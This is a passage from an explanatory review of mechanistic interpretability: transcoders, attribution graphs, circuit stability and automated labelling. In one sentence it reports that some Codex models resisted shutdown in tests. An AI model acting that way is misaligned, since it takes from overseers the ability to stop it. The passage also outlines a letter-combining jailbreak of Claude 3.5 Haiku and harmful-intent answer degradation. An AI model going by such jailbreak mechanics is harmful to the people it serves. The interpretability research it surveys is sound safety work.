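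There are signs of the same bias in language models. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma-2 2B, graphs from a CLT put almost all of the direct contributions to the answer in the first two layers, while graphs from per-layer transcoders spread them fairly evenly across layers.

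The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different conclusions about the same prompt. Gemma-2 2B completes a line of the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The CLT graph suggests that the model has simply memorised the line, but the per-layer graph includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote "selling" instead, and the edit had a similar effect on an invented licence. This is good evidence that Gemma uses a general step that the CLT graph leaves out, but it doesn't settle which graph is more accurate overall. The researchers accept that the CLT graph could be right in this case.

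### What shortcuts mean for multi-step reasoning

The tendency of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to skip steps matters most when testing whether a model uses intermediate steps at all. For example, a CLT could make a model that gets from Dallas to Austin by first looking up Texas resemble one that has memorised a direct link between the two cities.

The same property is the main advantage of CLTs. Shorter paths (2.3 steps on average instead of 3.7) leave fewer places where a missing feature can break the chain. Merging steps is harmless when several layers only strengthen the same signal. Models have a reason to keep strengthening a signal, because the residual stream often grows from layer to layer, making older information relatively weaker unless something amplifies it. But if the original model has the loop between Copenhagen and Denmark features that is missing from the CLT graph, the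 CLT has left out an interaction between two different concepts, much as it left out a step in the Boolean network.

The bias is only towards too few steps, so it gives little reason to doubt the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph, which shortcutting would tend to remove. It gives more reason to doubt the direct path from Dallas to Austin in the same graph, which could come from the model or from the CLT. In general, the presence of an intermediate step in a CLT graph is better evidence about the model than its absence.

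This problem also occurs without transcoders. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* gives four lines of evidence that a pruning method for models with few non-zero weights finds misleading circuits. It argues that researchers should not judge circuits only by how small they are and how well they do the task.

### The greater-than circuit traced again

The greater-than task allows a comparison between tracing and patching on the same model. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used per-layer features to study this circuit in GPT-2 small. The interpretability company Goodfire later studied the same circuit with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of about 590,000 features in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

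Goodfire built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers. They then changed the start year and measured how much each feature raised or lowered the logit of every possible end year.

The results broadly agree with the patched circuit. Information flows from the "11" to the final position, where features in the later layers make larger years more likely. Some of these features are also active before larger numbers in other contexts, such as prices and measurements. The patched circuit similarly worked on price ranges.

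The details agree less well. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons that favour different years depending on the start year, but Goodfire's most influential features often did not vary in this way. One favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even when the start year was 1790. Others were extremely narrow, including one that affected the answer only when the start year was 11. A fairly influential feature even favoured smaller years. Another promoted even years after odd ones and was also active in phrases such as "pros and cons", which have no obvious connection to the task.

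Some of this messiness probably comes from choosing features on a single prompt. A feature can be useful for the start year 1711 by favouring everything above 12. The patching study combined results from many start years, and Goodfire suggests that doing the same with features might give a cleaner circuit.

The study is evidence that the two methods find the same part of the computation, but not that they find the same algorithm. Goodfire measured the features' direct contributions to the logits but did not steer the features. A stronger test would keep only the traced features working normally and compare the resulting probability difference with the patched circuit's 72.7%.

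### Whether the same circuit turns up twice

A method that finds a model's real circuit should find roughly the same one when researchers repeat the search with similar data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested whether EAP and its variants do this on three standard tasks: greater-than, subject–verb agreement and choosing the right name to end a sentence.

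In GPT-2 small, an edge's importance varied from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation of the exact patching effect was often about half the mean, while that of EAP's estimates was often larger than the mean. The variation in the exact effect reflects real differences in how the model handles each prompt, and the additional variation in EAP's estimates comes from the approximation.

The researchers then repeated the whole search on altered sets of prompts, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either one. Two 100-edge circuits that share 72 edges have an index of 72/128 = 0.56. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

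| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same set, with repeats | 0.56 | 44% |
| Drawing new sets from a wider range | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.80 | 15% |

The paraphrasing figures leave out subject–verb agreement, and circuits for that task had errors of around 75% in one of the Llama models, so we can't conclude that paraphrasing matters less than resampling. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled sets. The typical circuit in their study does not meet this standard.

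Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced part of the problem to EAP with integrated gradients. That method multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient along the path, which is inaccurate if the activation changes unevenly. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 in the first half of the path and from 3 to 4 in the second, and the gradient is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. The true effect is 3, but the method gives 4 × 0.5 = 2. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies each part of the change by the gradient over that part and adds the results, which gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. After resampling, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as the older method's, and often more.

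Even with better estimates, circuits still depended on how prompts were worded. In GPT-2 small, sentence templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Chandna and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added "As expected," to a prompt about nationality. Wu and colleagues argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because people can phrase a task in endless ways. They found no strong evidence that training models to have sparser weights solves this problem.

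They are less worried by circuits whose faithfulness varies widely between prompts. Faithfulness is a ratio, so it can become extreme when the full model's response is small. If the full model's score changes by 0.60 and the circuit's by 0.68, faithfulness is 1.13. If the changes are 0.02 and 0.10, faithfulness is 5, although the circuit is off by 0.08 in both cases.

### Different edges, same computation

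Two circuits can differ because one search made a mistake or because both are valid. Méloux and colleagues applied the same method with two different settings to the instruction-tuned Llama model on the greater-than task. The resulting circuits had 28 and 10 edges and shared only three (an overlap of 0.086), but their circuit errors were almost the same, at 19% and 20%.

More data would reduce sampling noise, but it would not single out one explanation if several fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks that had learned simple Boolean functions and were small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and more than one algorithm could pass the causal tests that researchers use to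 match an algorithm to a network.

Makou and colleagues found a milder version of this in language models. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on copying a token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. Separate searches with rare, common and intermediate tokens produced 75 circuits. Edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised for particular token frequencies. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance.

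To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or use a memorised answer, depending on a cue. The same tests correctly detected separate mechanisms in these models. This makes the result for token frequency more convincing, though it does not rule out specialisation among features within a component.

Low overlap between two circuits is weak evidence that a model uses different mechanisms. A better test is to run each circuit on the prompts used to find the other. The same applies to the sentence templates that Wu and colleagues studied. High overlap between repeated searches is also not enough to show that a circuit is the real one, since a method could make the same mistake every time.

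### Self-repair and the choice of ablation

One reason a model can have multiple valid circuits is self-repair, in which components such as backup attention heads compensate for others that are removed. If either of two routes can do a job, a search that removes edges one at a time can safely remove the first route it tests but must then keep the second. Makou and colleagues suggest that small differences in token frequency can change which route the search keeps.

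A researcher who suspects that self-repair is hiding a component's importance can ablate the component and its suspected backup together. If the behaviour survives each separate ablation but not the joint one, the two are probably alternative routes to that behaviour.

The same problem affects attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues note that inactive features could become active after an ablation and dampen its effect. The rank correlation suggests that this doesn't usually overwhelm the predicted effects. But they froze attention patterns and fixed the MLP outputs in the first three layers from each ablated feature, so the test excluded some of the ways a model could compensate for an ablation.

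*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that seemingly minor changes in the ablation method had large effects on the faithfulness score of the same circuit. It compared seven earlier studies, including the one on greater-than, and no two used the same method. The studies differed, for example, in whether they ablated components or edges, what values they substituted, and whether they did so at every token position.

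Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. Replacing activations with their average over similar prompts keeps whatever those prompts have in common, such as their grammar, so the circuit has to supply only the information that varies. Replacing activations with zero removes the shared information too, so the same circuit may fail. The two scores are compatible because they measure different things.

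An evaluation can also make a circuit look better than it is by keeping edges that the search did not select. If a search selects one of the 100 edges leaving an attention head, some evaluations keep all 100 because the head is in the circuit, while stricter ones keep only the selected edge. Makou and colleagues found that the looser method raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

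### Benchmarks and a search without corrupted prompts

A shared benchmark makes scores more comparable by fixing such choices in advance. Aaron Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025, and Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP with integrated gradients has the best average performance on it. But Méloux and colleagues found that circuits from the same family of methods are unstable and can change when the prompts change.

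*Beyond Patching*, a proposal from November 2026, tries to make the search itself more consistent by doing without corrupted prompts. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, starts with several paraphrases of each prompt:

1. It calculates how the model's loss responds to each parameter and averages these gradients over the paraphrases, which reduces the effect of wording.
2. Within each layer, separately for attention and MLPs, it finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in these averages across prompts.
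3. It scores each attention head or MLP matrix by its share of those directions, multiplied by how closely the gradients in that part of the layer agree across prompts.

The researchers tested the method on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. It did about as well as EAP methods or better, and its ten highest-ranked heads for the name task all belonged to the circuit that researchers had worked out by hand. The method can search for a circuit without a contrast, but testing the circuit still required one because the evaluation used corrupted activations. If different wordings use different circuits, averaging over them would capture what they share, which may not be a complete circuit for any of them.

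### Graphs as hypotheses

Ameisen and colleagues' defence is that a graph only supplies hypotheses, and that steering the original model is the real test.

Intervention experiments are a good answer to the objection that a graph's numbers are inaccurate, as long as the claim is rough. Swapping Texas features for California ones changes Haiku's answer to "Sacramento", and that effect on Haiku is real regardless of the transcoder's errors. But graphs also imply much more detailed predictions, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, and most of those remain untested.

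Interventions are a weaker defence against the objection that several circuits fit. They can show that a mechanism influences the answer, but another mechanism might pass the same test. Sampling noise is less of a concern, because each graph explains one prompt rather than an average over many. However, the explanation may not hold for other prompts, and researchers can check this only by repeating the intervention on them, as Lindsey and colleagues did with 25 poems.

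Interventions can also fail to reveal a shortcut. In the Boolean network, suppose a researcher suppresses the CLT feature that writes *e*, *g* and the answer. The answer disappears, as the graph predicts, but only because the original second layer no longer receives *e* and *g*. The graph passes the test even though it leaves out the second step.

A researcher could expose the error with a more specific intervention that leaves the first layer's output unchanged but stops the second layer from receiving it. The CLT graph has a direct route to the answer, so it predicts that the network will still produce the answer, but the original network no longer does.

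## What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph can be accurate and still miss the step a researcher wanted to understand. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The rate for ordinary conversations is probably lower, because their tools could not handle prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

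Lindsey and colleagues found that the method tends to fail when:

- the reasoning runs over several sentences, so that no single token is the obvious one to trace
- the prompt is long, or the model takes many internal steps before answering
- the prompt contains obscure names or garbled language
- the question is why the model did *not* do something
- the answer repeats a word from earlier in the prompt

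Repeating a word sounds easy to explain, but a graph with frozen attention leaves out the most interesting part.

### Why a head attends where it does

One prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the graph, features for the first "Sally" connect directly to the answer, so the model evidently copied the name, but the graph doesn't show why it copied that word. Earlier work on two-layer models had already explained this behaviour. An "induction head" attends to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word, "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method could be seen as a step backwards here.

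The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. The options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the "B" in the list of options but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by attributing attention scores to pairs of features. A head's score for attending from position *q* to position *k* is

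score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Each stream is approximately a sum of feature directions *v* multiplied by their activations *a*, so the score expands to

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + bias and error terms

where *i* runs over the features at *q* and *j* over those at *k*. Suppose a "needs a multiple-choice answer" feature has an activation of 2 at the final position, a "correct answer" feature has an activation of 3 on option B, and the term in brackets is 0.5. This pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score for attending to B.

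The head then converts its scores into attention weights that add up to 1. A position with a score of 3 gets 88% of the attention if the only other position scores 1, but 12% if the other position scores 5. Explaining one score is therefore not enough to explain where the head attends, and researchers still have to look through the other positions by hand.

An ordinary edge in an attribution graph doesn't show which attention heads matter, because it combines every route through the heads between two features. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. Across ten layers of GPT-2 small, where a signal can pass through any of 12 heads or skip them all at each layer, there are 13¹⁰ routes, or about 138 billion. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by using sparse autoencoder features at every layer and connecting only adjacent layers, so no route passes through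 more than one head. But these edges go through the original MLPs, so they are no longer exactly linear and may hold only for very similar inputs.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, some heads copy information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where "name of an aunt or uncle" features become active. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from these heads' input at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead.

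On the multiple-choice question, the important heads usually attend to "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. But error nodes hid some inputs to the "correct answer" features, so the researchers could only partly explain how Haiku recognises 1945 as correct.

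Sometimes a model's answer depends on which attention heads carry the information. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found one set of heads that attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another that attends to it when the colour clashes. They had expected the model to recall "yellow" and compare it with the colour in the question. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The original type of graph would be confusing here because similar "banana" features lead to opposite answers.

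The same attention heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Haiku seems to detect that 18 and 23 are 5 apart without first adding 18 and 5, so checking an answer may use a different mechanism from producing one.

### When harmful intent disrupts attention

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, used the same approach to study why Haiku gives wrong answers to users who say they plan to do harm. They wrote 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement of harmful intent.

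| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No harmful intent | 100% |
| Harmful intent | 48.1% |
| Harmful intent, "refuse and redirect" feature suppressed | 93% |
| Harmful intent, "harm detection" feature raised on the wrong answer | 81% |
| Harmful intent, base model before chat training | 100% |

The model still seemed to represent which answer was right. In 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. The heads that normally fetch the correct answer were often attending to the wrong option, which rules out a late step that reverses a correct choice.

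The cause was mainly an interaction between the "refuse and redirect" feature at the final position and "harm detection" features on the answer options, which lowered the options' attention scores. The "refuse and redirect" feature is active when the model detects a harmful request and offers an alternative. In a typical answer-selecting head, its interaction with the "harm detection" features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The "refuse and redirect" feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features.

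Suppressing the feature only in the queries of some middle-layer heads restored accuracy just as well as suppressing it everywhere. This is strong evidence that the feature works through attention. A graph with frozen attention would show the model copying the wrong letter but not why its attention had moved to that letter.

The score of 48.1% is about what random guessing would give on questions with two options. A model that reliably withheld the right answer would score close to zero. The researchers describe the behaviour as withholding, but the result fits better with their finding that the competing interactions leave the two options with similar attention scores.

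The explanation is also incomplete. Raising "harm detection" on the wrong answer consistently restored accuracy, but suppressing it on the correct answer did not. Harm detection may be spread over many features and layers, and the "refuse and redirect" feature interacts with unexplained error terms.

### Replacing the attention layers

Another approach is to replace attention layers with interpretable components, just as transcoders replace MLPs. Kamath and colleagues tried "multi-token transcoders", whose features carry information between positions, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

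*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) uses a different stand-in, Lorsa. Combining it with transcoders gave a clear graph of how a two-layer model repeats an earlier phrase, but the model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour. In February 2026, the OpenMOSS team introduced "complete replacement models", which use Lorsa and transcoders together, according to the release notes for its *Llamascopium*. The Qwen3-1.7B graphs with attention nodes use this type of model, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. The models are "complete" in that both attention and MLP layers have a stand-in, but the stand-ins can still have errors.

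ACC++, a method from the 2026 conference paper *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looks for the small subspaces of the activations that cause a head to attend to a particular token. It uses a single run of the original model and doesn't need a replacement model.

Researchers can also simplify the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. On ten pruned graphs, explaining 90% of the attribution took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in the original model. In one example, five heads performed a task that had involved more than forty. The simpler circuit is in the retrained model, though, and the original may work differently.

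### Responses that the model suppressed

Attribution graphs show only active features, so they leave out features that other features suppressed. In Haiku's circuit for declining to answer, for example, a familiar name suppresses the "can't answer" features. Suppose one of these features receives 3 from the chat format and −4 from the name. The total is −1, so the feature is inactive and doesn't appear in the graph. Without the name, its value would be 3, and the model might have declined to answer.

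The usual remedy is to compare two similar prompts and study the features that are active on at least one of them. Lindsey and colleagues did this with prompts about Michael Jordan and the invented name Michael Batkin. They also used a paired prompt to study a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreak asked Haiku to combine the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. Haiku wrote the word and began to answer before refusing.

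The graphs for the start of the jailbroken answer contained features for giving instructions and repeating words, but didn't show why Haiku hadn't refused immediately. The researchers therefore compared them with a graph for a direct request, which Haiku refuses. In that graph, features for "make" and "bomb" activate "making a bomb" features, which lead to a refusal. In the jailbreak, the "making a bomb" features became active only after Haiku itself had written "To make a bomb".

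Activating one of them earlier, at 10 times its later strength, could make Haiku refuse immediately. Activating more general "bomb" features raised the probability of a refusal to at most 6%. The model had apparently represented the topic without connecting it to the request for instructions.

This case also shows how freezing attention can mislead. Features for the start of a new sentence seemed to help Haiku break off and refuse. When the researchers set these features to zero with attention frozen, Haiku still refused, but with different wording. When they set them to zero and let attention change, Haiku continued with the instructions.

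Paired prompts require researchers to guess which response the model might have suppressed. This gives up much of the appeal of attribution graphs, their ability to reveal mechanisms nobody thought to look for. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that would become active after a single ablation. That would find the "can't answer" feature in the example above, but it would miss a feature suppressed by two inputs when either alone would keep it inactive.

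### What error nodes hide

An error node has no incoming edges, so tracing stops there. Ameisen and colleagues describe a malware request written with scrambled letters and random capitals. Haiku refused it, and refusal features were active at the start of its response. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what had triggered the refusal.

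A transcoder produces more errors on unusual inputs because it has a limited number of features and learns the ones most useful on its training text. It is less likely to have features for obscure people or garbled words, even if the original model represents them well. Graphs are therefore least informative on inputs such as disguised harmful requests, where an explanation would be especially useful.

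Error nodes often prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits on ordinary prompts too, according to the 2025 review of open-model replications introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath.

Larger transcoders reduce reconstruction error, but with diminishing returns. Using all of the model's own neurons as nodes removes the error, but the resulting graph is too large for a person to read. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a replacement score of 1.0 for this approach. With only 10 to 100 active units, one of the two kinds of transcoder tested scored higher than the neurons and the other did not.

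### From one prompt to general rules

Even a graph without errors would explain only one prompt. The 2025 review compares graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on a single run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it can't show on its own how the model adds numbers in general. Researchers found the helix representation of numbers by studying many numbers together. The review suggests that transcoders may "shatter" such structures into separate features.

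Transcoders may make it possible to find general rules. *Circuit Insights* (2025) separates the direct part of each virtual weight from the feature's activation. This direct part is the same on every prompt, since it is the dot product of the direction one feature writes to and the direction a later feature reads from.

The features' directions overlap, and the resulting interference makes these connections hard to interpret. In the earlier example with three concepts in two dimensions, a feature that writes along A = (1, 0) has a connection of −0.5 to one that reads along B = (−0.5, 0.87). This looks like suppression, but the connection has no effect if the two concepts never occur together.

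The weighting that Ameisen and colleagues use to filter out such connections is

V × E[a_source · a_target] / E[a_target]

where V is the fixed connection and E is an average over many texts. A connection of 5 between features that are never active together scores 0. But if a source feature has an activation of 20 whenever its target is active, even a connection of 0.1 scores 2. The ranking can therefore depend more on which features occur together than on how they are connected.

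The approach has worked better in narrow areas. Lindsey and colleagues used these scores in Haiku to find features for assassination, criminals and blackmail that feed into a general "harmful request" feature. Ameisen and colleagues could interpret most connections between addition features after leaving out features unrelated to addition.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured interference directly in a one-layer transformer. In one example, the model has to predict the "E" that follows the token "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make the predictions worse. It can't be a transcoder error, because it runs straight from an input token to an output token.

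Each connection was scored on effectiveness, which is how much it changes the output probabilities, and on helpfulness, which is how much worse the predictions become without it. The connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the strongest ones from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

Some large connections make sense. For example, the largest ones from a feature for Chinese text were to pieces of Chinese characters. Across the whole model, the most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

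Removing the least effective 70% of connections lowered the probability of the correct token by about 1% on a typical prediction, and removing 85% lowered it by about 7%. But writing out every connection between the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs gives about 331 million, so removing 85% still leaves about 50 million. The model has only 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the connections provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters.

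The model's loss was still falling when training ended, so a fully trained model might have a different share of harmful connections. But about half of the connections in a random sample were helpful on average, which suggests that better filtering alone won't make the model readable. Turner and colleagues think researchers need better units than the current tokens and features.

### Which gaps matter most for each kind of study

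Each attribution graph explains the answer to only one prompt, which is probably the biggest problem for studies of social bias, since a bias is a pattern across many people or groups. Comparing graphs is difficult because different features can serve the same function on different prompts. Suppressed features also matter, because a model trained to avoid stereotypes may still activate stereotype features in some contexts and suppress them in others. The matched prompts that bias researchers already use would make such features easier to look for. Researchers would also need to check that error nodes are equally common for each group, because a transcoder may represent common names better than rare ones.

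For cognitive tasks, the main thing attribution graphs leave out is how the model chooses where to attend. In the false-belief stories, an ordinary graph might show that Llama-3-70B-Instruct copied "coffee" but would leave out the lookback that selected it. Attributing attention scores to pairs of features is a natural way to study this, and Kamath and colleagues list such binding problems among the applications they want to explore.

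Error nodes and prompt length matter most for multi-step reasoning, because the graph loses information at each step. This is less of a problem for short questions such as the one about Dallas, which need few steps and end in a single informative token. Written reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, and the important decision may not correspond to any one of them. Lindsey and colleagues think graphs could eventually help to audit models for deception or hidden goals, but they warn that the current method would very likely miss important computation. Finding no problem would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

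## Labour, computing cost and the choice of units

Auditing a model with attribution graphs would mean reading thousands of them. A researcher can take one to two hours to group and label the features for a single prompt, according to Lindsey and colleagues, as cited by Ameen Patel, Max Zhang and Nathan Hu in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. If about one graph in four gives satisfying insight, as Lindsey's team found, each useful graph takes roughly four to eight hours, or less if researchers abandon the poor ones early. Steering experiments to test the graph add to this time.

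### What a new model costs

Training transcoders for a new model is a large job, as a rough calculation shows. In GPT-2 small, each feature of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has an encoder vector of 768 numbers and a decoder vector of the same length for every layer it writes to, which is 6.5 layers on average. The CLT that Goodfire used for the greater-than task had about 590,000 features, so its number of parameters was roughly

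590,000 × 768 × (1 + 6.5) ≈ 3.4 billion

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, so the CLT was about 27 times the size of the model. Adam, a common training algorithm, needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter at 32-bit precision, or about 54 gigabytes for the CLT.

Each feature also needs more parameters in a larger model. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so a CLT feature would need about 72,000 parameters, compared with 5,760 in GPT-2 small. A per-layer feature in Llama would need only 8,192. This is probably one reason most larger open models have only per-layer transcoders.

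Training also requires the inputs and outputs of every MLP over a large amount of text. For GPT-2 small, storing these for a billion tokens would take about 37 terabytes at two bytes per number, so some tools recompute them as needed. Tracing can also run out of memory, as it did when Shen and colleagues ran the graph-based error detector CRV on an 8-billion-parameter model.

Patching avoids the computing that transcoders require, but both kinds of method need access to the model's weights. Companies that offer a model only through an app or a paid interface don't give outsiders this access. Google DeepMind's December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mentions that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted being shut down in another group's tests. DeepMind's researchers could not investigate why, because the models are closed.

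### Automating the labels

Patel, Zhang and Hu handed the labelling and grouping to a language model, GPT-5 mini. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model describes each feature, using five texts that strongly activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses.
2. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and sorts them into named supernodes.
3. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50, adding each to a supernode or leaving it out as irrelevant.
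4. It merges supernodes that mean the same thing, drops unhelpful ones and moves misplaced features.

This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

The researchers compared the results with human work on 15 graphs of Gemma-2 2B that people had already annotated. They gave a judge model a description of one supernode and tested whether it could pick which one of ten features belonged to the supernode, and which five of ten texts activated the supernode's features.

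| Supernodes | Right feature | Right texts |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automated, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automated, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The automated supernodes look better than the human ones on the first test, but the comparison may be unfair. The test's wrong options were features left out of the supernodes. People grouped about 34 features per graph, so they probably left out many that would have fitted, which would be hard to reject as wrong options. The full procedure grouped about 208, so the features left over were more likely to be unrelated and easy to reject. On the second test, people and the model did about equally well.

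A supernode can pass both tests even if its label misdescribes its role in the computation. Patel and colleagues therefore also used 100 two-step questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The procedure found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of the questions. For two of the other three, it missed relevant features that were in the graph, and for the third, the pruned graph had none. Setting the supernode's features to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely.

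This is much better evidence that the supernodes are meaningful, but it comes from a task where the researchers knew what to look for. The procedure did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the structure people had already found. Researchers needed an operand plot to tell a "6 + 9" feature from a general "sum ends in 5" feature, and five example texts are unlikely to be enough.

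The researchers also searched without a particular mechanism in mind. They built graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, labelled them automatically and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each was. A person then looked at the top ten and found two worth reporting. Labelling all the graphs automatically would cost about $50, at 5 cents each, while a person spending one to two hours on each would need six months to a year of full-time work.

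In one of the two graphs, the model predicts "Fork" after "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North". Features for rivers are active although the text hasn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. But a learned association between "follow the North" and rivers could produce the same graph, and only an intervention could distinguish the two explanations. In the other graph, several categories of Academy Award are active at once as possible continuations. Two interesting graphs in 1,000 is a low yield, but no person read 990 of the graphs, and some of those may also have been interesting.

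### Grouping by what components do

Patel and colleagues' procedure ignores each feature's layer, token position and connections to other features. Arora and colleagues, who had traced the Dallas question through Llama's own neurons, use each neuron's inputs and outputs directly in a second system, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). For each neuron on each prompt, ADAG calculates how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely next token, and it stores these as two lists of numbers.

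They then measure how similar two neurons are. If *a* is the cosine similarity of their input lists and *b* that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero, the similarity is

2ab / (a + b)

averaged over the prompts on which both neurons appear. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3, the result is 0.45, lower than the ordinary average of 0.6. If *b* is zero, so is the result. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions therefore tend to end up in different groups. This matters for steering, because opposite effects within a group would partly cancel out. When the researchers made 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14% to 20% for three standard clustering methods.

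One language model then describes each group, and another predicts the numbers in the group's lists from the description alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers. On eight groups from the capitals task, automated descriptions of the inputs averaged about the same score as human ones (0.77 versus 0.78), and automated descriptions of the outputs averaged higher than human ones (0.81 versus 0.65).

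Arora and colleagues also found a weakness in labels based on the text around a strong activation. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a typical neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, the cause was increasingly often further back. A short excerpt given to a person or a language model may therefore leave out what activated the neuron.

A person still has to choose how many groups to make, and there is little in the data to guide the choice. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, compares a neuron's similarity to its own group with its similarity to the nearest other group. The chosen method scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. The neurons evidently don't fall into clearly separate groups, so the borders of a supernode are partly arbitrary even when an algorithm sets them. The groups can still be useful. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the researchers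 could steer some of them to influence a jailbreak that elicits harmful medical advice.

Neither set of description scores depends on whether the underlying graph is right. If a CLT has merged two of the model's steps into one feature, a language model can still describe that feature accurately and earn a high score. Automated labelling makes it easy to produce thousands of readable graphs, but each intervention still requires a specific hypothesis about the prompt. So far, automation has reduced the labour of reading graphs more than the labour of checking them.

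### Attribution on benchmark failures

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested attribution on more realistic material than the Dallas prompt. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, they used it to study why small Qwen3 models fail on four common benchmarks.

As a starting point for each failure, the researchers looked for the first token at which the response went wrong. Four language models each proposed one, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. The researchers then looked for an alternative token that would correct the response. They kept only cases where the model had preferred the wrong token by more than 1 logit, or odds of at least 2.7 to 1.

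| Benchmark | Average input | Failures | Usable for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 54 tokens | 265 | 20.8% |
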